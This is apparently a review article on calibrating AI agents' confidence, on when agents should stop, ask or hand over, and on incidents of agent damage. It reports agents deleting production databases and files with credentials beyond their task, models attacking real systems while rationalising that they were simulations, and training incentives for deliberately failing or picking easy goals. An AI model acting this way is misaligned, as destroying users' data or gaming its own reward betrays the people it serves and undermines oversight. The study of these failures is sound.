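Before any training, token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each word it writes, was already a good predictor of failure. It beat trained confidence on ALFWorld and came close on TextWorld and WebShop. Training then lowered its AUROC to 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop. An operator who already monitors token probabilities would therefore gain trained confidence as a signal but lose token entropy.

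The exact formula for the confidence reward made little difference on WebShop. Six different confidence rewards, including the improper one based on absolute error, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a task reward alone. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks successes above failures, so this doesn't show that an improper rule would produce calibrated probabilities.

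### Training on live runs

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own attempts in ALFWorld, using 120 rounds of four tasks, with six attempts at each task. Across four versions of the confidence reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 19–20% of its tasks after training, compared with 20% before. A control that rewarded only the correct format left ECE at 0.43.

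Most of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failing runs are long, so only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs. Its mean confidence was 0.48, which training lowered to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.054, where lower is better. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

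The agents also got better at discriminating between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail, but this improvement was smaller. AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Training mainly improved the agent's ability to recognise which tasks would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task over the first three steps, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable gain for any version. The trained agent did recognise hard tasks earlier. In a separate check, the untrained agent's most likely answer at the first step was exactly 0.5 on all 64 tasks. Training raised first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Hathidara attributes this to tasks where all six attempts end the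 same way, because training then moves the agent's confidence towards that result at every step, including the first.

Training might still not help an operator who uses the agent's confidence to choose tasks. If the operator had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the success rate would have been 36% before training and 35–36% after. Training made little difference here because the untrained agent could already rank tasks once it had seen some results.

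These experiments used small 2024 models in text environments, with one training run per version. The 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, within the margin of error. In TextWorld, the agent got slightly better at distinguishing attempts at the same task early on, but Hathidara could not tell whether the confidence reward or more consistent formatting caused this. On live WebShop, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to measure anything. It is unknown whether the same training would help a frontier agent on a long software task.

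### Confidence depends on the tool

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They measured its mean confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings: without a tool, with a tool described only in the prompt, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool.

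| Tool and question set | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat having searched as evidence that it is right.

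That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical. Confidence on the mathematical questions also started at 97%, so it had almost no room to rise. Even in the best case, the model was 87% confident in its wrong answers.

The researchers then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions not used in training, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. AUROC also rose, from 0.70 to 0.76 and from 0.78 to 0.84, so training did more than lower every estimate. The same reward helped agents that used a code interpreter, but their ECE stayed above 0.5 on the difficult AIME problems.

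### Failing on purpose, playing safe and choosing easy goals

An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, *p*, earns an average confidence reward of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the result is certain. An agent with an even chance of success would earn 0.75 by trying and 1 by failing deliberately and predicting failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens. When they trained a small model on the confidence reward alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

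Adding a reward for success can remove the incentive. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, an honest model earns

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

on average, so a better chance of success always pays more. Doubling the weight on calibration changes this to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, and the model does better by giving up. Tan and colleagues tested that weight on a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems it fell to zero, though on two other question sets it hardly changed. With the original weight, accuracy mostly stayed close to normal.

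Xuan and colleagues had less success with the original weight, under which their smallest search agent's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. This may be because raising the chance of success *p* from 0 to 0.2 increases *p*² by only 0.04, so the model gains very little by trying on hard questions. Their own reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If it weights calibration equally for right and wrong answers, an honest model earns *p* plus a multiple of *p*², and the same improvement is worth at least 0.2. With this reward, accuracy recovered to 46%, but ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 under the original weight.

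Under a proper rule, a middling estimate is the best answer only if the agent has no better information. But Hathidara's live training did not use a purely proper reward. Two of the four versions added a small bonus for confidence near 0.5, to stop the agent from always answering 0 or 1. In the simpler of the two, the bonus was 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), which moves the best answer from *p* to (*p* + 0.2) ÷ 1.4. If the chance of success is 5.7%, the best answer becomes 18%. The trained agent's mean confidence was 16%, so the bonus probably explains much of its remaining overconfidence.

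In these experiments the researchers chose the tasks, so the agents could not pick easier ones. If an agent set its own goals, the reward would favour unambitious ones, because *p*² is highest when success is certain. A plain success reward would have the same effect. Training the agents in Kanke's study on their results, for example, might simply have taught them to set low thresholds for their own experiments. The developer therefore has to fix the goal and check the outcome independently. If a lenient judge supplies the labels instead, an agent scores best by reporting the probability that the judge will approve its work, and training could then make the agent more confident in its false successes.

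### Does trained confidence transfer?

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained model on six other question sets. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, but ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That was still much better than the 0.46 of the model trained only on correctness. Their mathematics-trained model transferred less well, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.25. Holistic Trajectory Calibration also found, as with the HotpotQA model, that AUROC hardly changed on new tasks but ECE rose.

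Xuan and colleagues trained their search agents on a stored copy of Wikipedia and tested them with a live web search service. The agents remained better calibrated than ordinarily trained ones, with almost the same accuracy. The benefits of the training can therefore carry over to a noisier version of the same tool, but the task was still to answer short factual questions.

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment. The TextWorld result therefore shows that the method can work again after retraining, but not that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another. For example, an agent trained to forecast its success at household games might not be able to forecast its success at changing a customer's booking.

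### Did earlier training cause the problem?

Post-training teaches a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to follow instructions, behave as people prefer and solve problems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training damages calibration because developers optimise accuracy and generally do not measure calibration. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also call for training that preserves uncertainty. They consider the problem especially serious for agents, because an agent's misjudgements affect every later step.

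There is good evidence that instruction tuning worsens calibration on short questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to each option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the largest Llama model to 32 for the smallest Gemma. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting an agent's work as somebody else's might therefore reduce its overconfidence without adding to its running costs.

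Calibration depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that a model trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while one trained on preferences between answers did not. The loss of calibration also appears to be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on correct examples lowered expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034 in a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

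Other results on how training affects calibration are mixed. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. They did not compare the reasoning models with base models, so reasoning may only have repaired some of the earlier damage. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one model in several ways and measured its confidence on mathematics problems from token probabilities. Before the model reasoned, reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC of its confidence from 0.59 to 0.32, meaning that it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After reasoning, however, this version's confidence was more useful than that of any other version. Voting among only the most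 confident tenth of its attempts raised accuracy from 57% to 63%.

Base models are also much worse at *stating* a probability than at assigning one to an answer option. When asked for its confidence on HotpotQA, the base model in Damani and colleagues' experiment had an ECE of 0.53, which was worse than the model's ECE after ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that forecasts whether a forty-step task will succeed has to state a probability about events that have not happened yet. All of these comparisons concern single answers, so they are not evidence that base models could ever make such forecasts, and undoing the effects of post-training would probably not be enough to produce that ability.

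## When should an agent stop, ask or hand over?

An estimated chance of success becomes useful when an agent or its operator uses it to decide whether to carry on, ask a question, look something up, hand over or give up. The best choice depends on how likely each outcome is and what it is worth.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a success is worth 10, a failure costs 40, and handing the task to a person yields 7. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, acting is worth on average

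10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

This is more than 7 only if *p* is above 0.94. If somebody can repair a failure for 2, acting is worth 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2, and *p* needs to be above only 0.75. In general, if *S* is the value of a success, *C* the cost of a failure and *H* the value of handing over, the agent should act when

*p* > (*H* + *C*) ÷ (*S* + *C*)

The threshold of 0.5 in Barkan and colleagues' contracts is the case where *S* and *C* are both 1 and *H* is 0.

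Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 0.95 when the true chance is 0.6. Its estimate is above both thresholds, so it acts in either case. If a failure is worth −40, acting is worth −10 on average, which is 17 less than handing over. If the failure can be repaired and is worth only −2, acting is worth 5.2, which is 1.8 less than handing over. Making failures easy to repair therefore removes almost 90% of the loss from this overconfidence without changing the agent.

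### Choosing which tasks to attempt

C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to answer follows the same reasoning. As Lin and colleagues present it, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and *λ* for abstaining, so the classifier should answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *λ*. In the example above, a failure is 50 worse than a success and handing over is 3 worse, so *λ* = 3/50 = 0.06 and the threshold is again 0.94.

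In selective prediction, an agent attempts only the tasks where its confidence meets a threshold. Coverage is the share of tasks it attempts, and risk is the share of those attempts that fail. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Its shape depends only on how well the agent's confidence ranks the tasks.

The curve does not show where to stop. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of the 40 tasks it is most confident about, 85% of the next 40 and 40% of the last 20. The operator hands over every task the agent does not attempt.

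| Coverage | Risk | Average value, failure costs 40 | Average value, repair costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 2% | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 8.5% | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 0.6 | 7.7 |

For the same agent and curve, the best of these four coverage levels is 40% when a failure counts as a loss of 40, and 80% when a repair counts as a loss of 2.

So far, handing over has been worth 7, but its value depends on who takes the task. It is worth 7 if that person succeeds 98% of the time and their time costs 2, since 50 × 0.98 − 40 − 2 = 7. On a harder task, the same person might succeed only 84% of the time, which would make handing over worth 0. An agent with an 85% chance of success on both tasks should hand over the easier one and do the harder one itself.

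Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. The system learns to hand over when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting the expert. This requires records of how the expert performs on similar tasks. Common training objectives based on confidence can fail to find the best rule for handing over, even with unlimited data, according to a proof by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag that Lin and colleagues cite.

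### Equal risk, different remedies

Over a long run, a fixed risk threshold can fail even if the risk estimate is perfect, because the best action can differ between runs with the same risk. Suppose giving up is worth 0, and two runs each have a 40% chance of success, which makes continuing worth −20. In the first run, the agent is struggling with accounting software that a specialist knows well, so handing over is worth 7 and is the best choice. In the second, success depends on whether a supplier accepts an unusual order, and the specialist has no better chance than the agent. Handing over is then worth −22 because it also uses the specialist's time, so giving up is best.

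Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that an overseer should estimate the intervention advantage:

advantage of *i* = expected value of doing *i* now − expected value of continuing

Handing over has an advantage of 27 in the accounting run and −2 in the supplier run. Both runs have the same risk score, so a threshold on risk must treat them alike, and recalibration cannot separate them.

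The researchers replayed ALFWorld runs by small agents to many intermediate points and, from each point, tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When a learned score for the risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions.

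Changing what the monitor learned to predict helped much more. A monitor trained to predict failure scored 0.51 below the best action on average, on a scale where a success is worth 1 and a failure −1 before costs. With the same inputs and kind of model, a monitor trained to predict the value of handing over scored 0.09 below the best action.

The researchers then ran 300 new tasks in which the small agent could hand over to GPT-5.4. When it handed over whenever predicted risk was high, it did so in 48% of runs, and the overall success rate was 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of all three actions handed over in 35% of runs, with an overall success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of only 40%.

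A failure cancelled out a success, so the best controller scored only 0.03 more per task than quitting every task at the start. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer. Training such a controller requires an environment that the developer can replay, which rules out many live systems.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

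Suppose an agent's next action has a 90% chance of success, and that success is worth 10, failure −40 and handing over 7. Acting without a check is then worth 5 on average. Suppose also that a check would show for certain whether the action will work, but would reduce the total value by 0.5. If the agent checks first and hands over when the result is bad, the average value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.5 = 9.2. If it checks after an irreversible action, the average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.5 = 4.5, which is worse than not checking.

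Lin and colleagues describe deciding when to ask for help as an optimal-stopping problem. An agent that waits may learn whether it needs help, but it may also pass the point where help is useful. A fairly accurate warning before an irreversible step can therefore be more useful than a perfect one afterwards.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents recognised the problem too late, which it calls post-hoc abstention. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They honestly reported that they could not rebook, but the traveller had already lost the original flight.

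### Asking, looking up and handing over

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old branch" and four branches fit the description. The agent should ask, because only the user knows which one they meant. If the agent doesn't know whether a branch contains unmerged work, it should check the version-control system, since the user may not know either. If the deletion depends on resolving a conflict in code the agent can't understand, it should hand over to a developer who can. The Alex Turner agent needed to look up an account in the directory and, if that failed, hand the problem back.

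A single confidence score cannot distinguish these situations. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. When request uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent must ask for clarification.

An agent that asks also has to choose a question. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that selects the question with the greatest expected information gain:

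gain(*q*) = *H*(intent) − average *H*(intent after the answer to *q*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely branches give 2 bits. Asking about a property that only one branch has gains 0.81 bits on average, and asking about one that two branches share gains 1 bit. Showing the user all four names and asking which one they meant gains the full 2 bits. Asking whether the user wants a confirmation email gains nothing. The agent should ask the best question only if the gain is worth interrupting the user.

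However, a question's value does not depend only on how many bits of information it provides. If deleting the wrong branch has a value of −40, guessing among four branches has an expected value of −27.5. A 1-bit question raises this to −15, still far worse than handing over. And if the user would be happy to lose any of the four, even a 2-bit question is a waste of time.

*CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than three other methods on all four coding agents tested. The methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea in training by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

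Questions also become less useful as a run goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), clarifying the goal at the right time let agents solve 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Nearly all of that benefit was gone after the first 10% of a run. Clarifying an input remained useful until about halfway through. Past the midpoint, agents that asked any question did worse than agents that never asked, possibly because they had to redo work based on a wrong assumption.

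### KnowNo and conformal prediction

An operator can choose an acceptable error rate and use past data to set the threshold at which the agent asks, instead of basing it on the consequences of acting or asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) does this with a method called KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan. The model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses a statistical procedure called conformal prediction to select which actions to keep. The robot acts if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

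The cut-off is calculated from past decisions for which the right action is known. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target error rate is 10%. Each decision's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. It would ask if two actions had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, but would carry out an action with a probability of 0.8 without asking.

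The actions kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This holds if new decisions are exchangeable with the past ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of situations. The 10% error rate is for all decisions, including those where the robot gets help. If the robot acts alone in half of them, all the errors could fall in that half, so up to 20% of its unassisted actions could be wrong.

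The guarantee weakens over several steps. If nothing is known about how errors at different steps depend on each other, the only safe bound on the chance of any error is the sum of the error rates at each step. With a 10% error rate per step, that bound is 50% after five steps and 100% after ten, when it guarantees nothing. The robot's earlier actions also determine what it faces later, so later decisions may not resemble the calibration data. KnowNo can instead calibrate on whole sequences of actions, which gives a single error rate for each run, but this still assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new model, tool or type of task can break that assumption.

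### Do agents stop when they should?

An agent should act less often when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 69 operations tasks such as deleting branches and rolling back releases. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. Five combinations of model and harness attempted every version, with confirmation prompts switched off.

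Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). When they acted, they touched the wrong target or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. Vaguely described targets caused most of these errors. Agents that acted did exactly what the user wanted in 68% of runs when the target was named precisely, compared with 9% when the description was vaguest.

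The share of runs in which agents asked the user ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The rate also depended on the harness. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it often stopped after a plan or dry run without asking. Ji and colleagues suggest that a dedicated tool for asking the user may explain the difference, but they did not test this separately.

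Having such a tool is not enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 software and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of missing pieces they asked about.

| Model | Task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing pieces asked about |
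|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% |

The test is demanding because an agent that misses even one gap normally fails the task. An agent that independently noticed each of four gaps 60% of the time would find all four in only 13% of attempts. Agents also had to explore before they could see most of the gaps. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore miss most of the information they need.

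Agents can ask better questions with training or a better harness. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a single agent solved 61% of underspecified software tasks, while a system of several agents solved more and saved its questions for the complex ones. The newest test, *SWE-Clar* (2026), covers 100 software jobs based on real freelance commissions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 67%, but that figure reflects coding ability as well as skill at asking the client the right questions.

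Models that plan for robots also tend to proceed when they should stop or ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that they should not carry out, such as fetching an object that was not there. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked for clarification most often, in 39.0% of cases. Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, did so in 16.5%. Across the six models, the rate was 41% when the object was missing but only 3% when several objects matched the description. Giving GPT-5.4 more reasoning made it less likely to decline or ask.

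Explicitly telling the robotics model to abstain when appropriate raised its abstention rate from 18% to 91% on a sample of 1,000 tasks. But the benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Some of the responses scored as failures also seem reasonable, such as planning to search for an object that is not in view.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each task on which the agent should act with a nearly identical one on which it should abstain. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. A model's ability to complete tasks only weakly predicted its ability to abstain, so more capable models will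 not necessarily be better at stopping.

In about 500,000 sessions analysed for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. These figures come from Claude's own classification of the sessions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the data don't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

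### The cost of stopping too often

Unnecessary caution has a price as well. In the example where failures cost 40, an agent with a 99% chance of success loses 2.5 by handing over. If it hands over so much that the reviewer falls behind or stops reading carefully, each handover is worth less than 7, and the threshold for acting should fall. HiL-Bench penalises excessive questions by combining the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant:

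Ask-F1 = 2 × relevance × coverage ÷ (relevance + coverage)

An agent that covers 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%.

Interrupting an agent can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotpotQA questions, these interventions cut the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The GLM-4.7 agent's success rate fell by at most four percentage points.

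Let *f* be the agent's usual failure rate, *r* the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and *d* the share of successful runs that they spoil. The change in the success rate is

*f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

Interventions therefore help only if the agent's failure rate, *f*, is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing runs they rescue and *d* is the share of successful runs they spoil. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with the small model Qwen3-8B, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interventions could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. At the same *r* and *d*, the success rate of an agent that failed only 30% of the time would fall by about 36 points.

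Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching interventions on. But an agent that fails 89% of the time would succeed on only about five of 50 tasks, so one pass gives a very rough estimate of how many successful runs the interventions would cause to fail.

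## How much damage do agents do when nobody reviews each step?

How cautious an agent should be depends on how much damage its failures do. Published incidents show how bad a single failure on a real system can be, but not how often such failures happen. Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail, but most use simulated systems where nobody loses anything.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for an API token (a key that lets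 a program send commands to a service), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send the delete command. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on.

Most of this account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and the stray token but disagrees with Crane on two points.

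The first is what the token could do. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything else. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that its set-up process made the widest kind the easiest to choose. Either way, the agent had access to everything in the account.

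Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about backups. Crane says that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so PocketOS was left with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. The chief executive confirmed this to Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. If so,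 the main harm was about two days of disruption to PocketOS and its customers.

News reports add further errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours is how long Crane had waited for an answer when he wrote his post. By then, customers were already working from the old copy. Mallett also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

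The only evidence of what the agent believed is its own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a version-control program, without a request. That rule did not literally cover the deletion, because the agent had sent the command to Railway, not git. A model can compose a plausible explanation from the record of a run whether or not that reasoning led to the action, so the explanation may not be the confession Crane calls it.

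### Test copies that led to live data

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes what followed.

The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties before rebuilding it. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and other content, and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared altogether because the instructions didn't include them.

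Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and put the data back.

In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files from a developer's Windows computer in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents this as an allegation because its source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well.

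For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test area called the "mirror", which contained 614 folders that were really links to the developer's live files. The agent followed these links when it cleared out the mirror. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus…*, attributes this to a clean-up script, written by the agent, that did not recognise the links correctly. The agent deleted about 55,550 files instead of about 7,300. It also destroyed the saved versions in the project's git repository, so git could still list thousands of files but could not restore them. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

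In all three cases, the agent seems to have mistaken live data for something disposable. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a fourth case, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. A rule that makes an agent pause when unsure might not have prevented any of these errors, because a confident agent would not have triggered it.

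Unlike many agents, those in the July and September cases recognised their failures and reported them honestly, but only after the data was gone.

### Two cases with less evidence

In the best-known earlier case, from July 2025, an assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite being instructed not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of an agent that looked capable in assessments but failed in use. The paper's other examples include OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

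The loss that looks most expensive is the deletion of a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* in autumn 2026, but it isn't clear whether an agent caused it. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edit. The programme director of TV4, the broadcaster, blamed human error and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. That doesn't rule out a person directing an AI tool at the time.

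TV4 says the backup did not work. The raw footage survives, so the production team can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to the following year. Without the server's logs, it is safer to treat this as a backup failure that may have involved an agent.

### When agents discount the evidence

An agent can also keep misjudging its environment as contrary evidence accumulates. Anthropic reported this in September 2026, after reviewing incidents in which its models had entered real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

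Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. Another model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had access to a full replica of the internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

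These models had instructions to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the comparison with fresh copies fits the earlier finding that what an agent has already written can lower its chance of success, even when nothing outside the agent has changed. The comparison is also a reason to doubt the PocketOS agent's account of its own mistake.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

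A list of incidents gives the number of known failures but not the number of runs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera also sells AI security software, so its list is best used as a source of cases to investigate.

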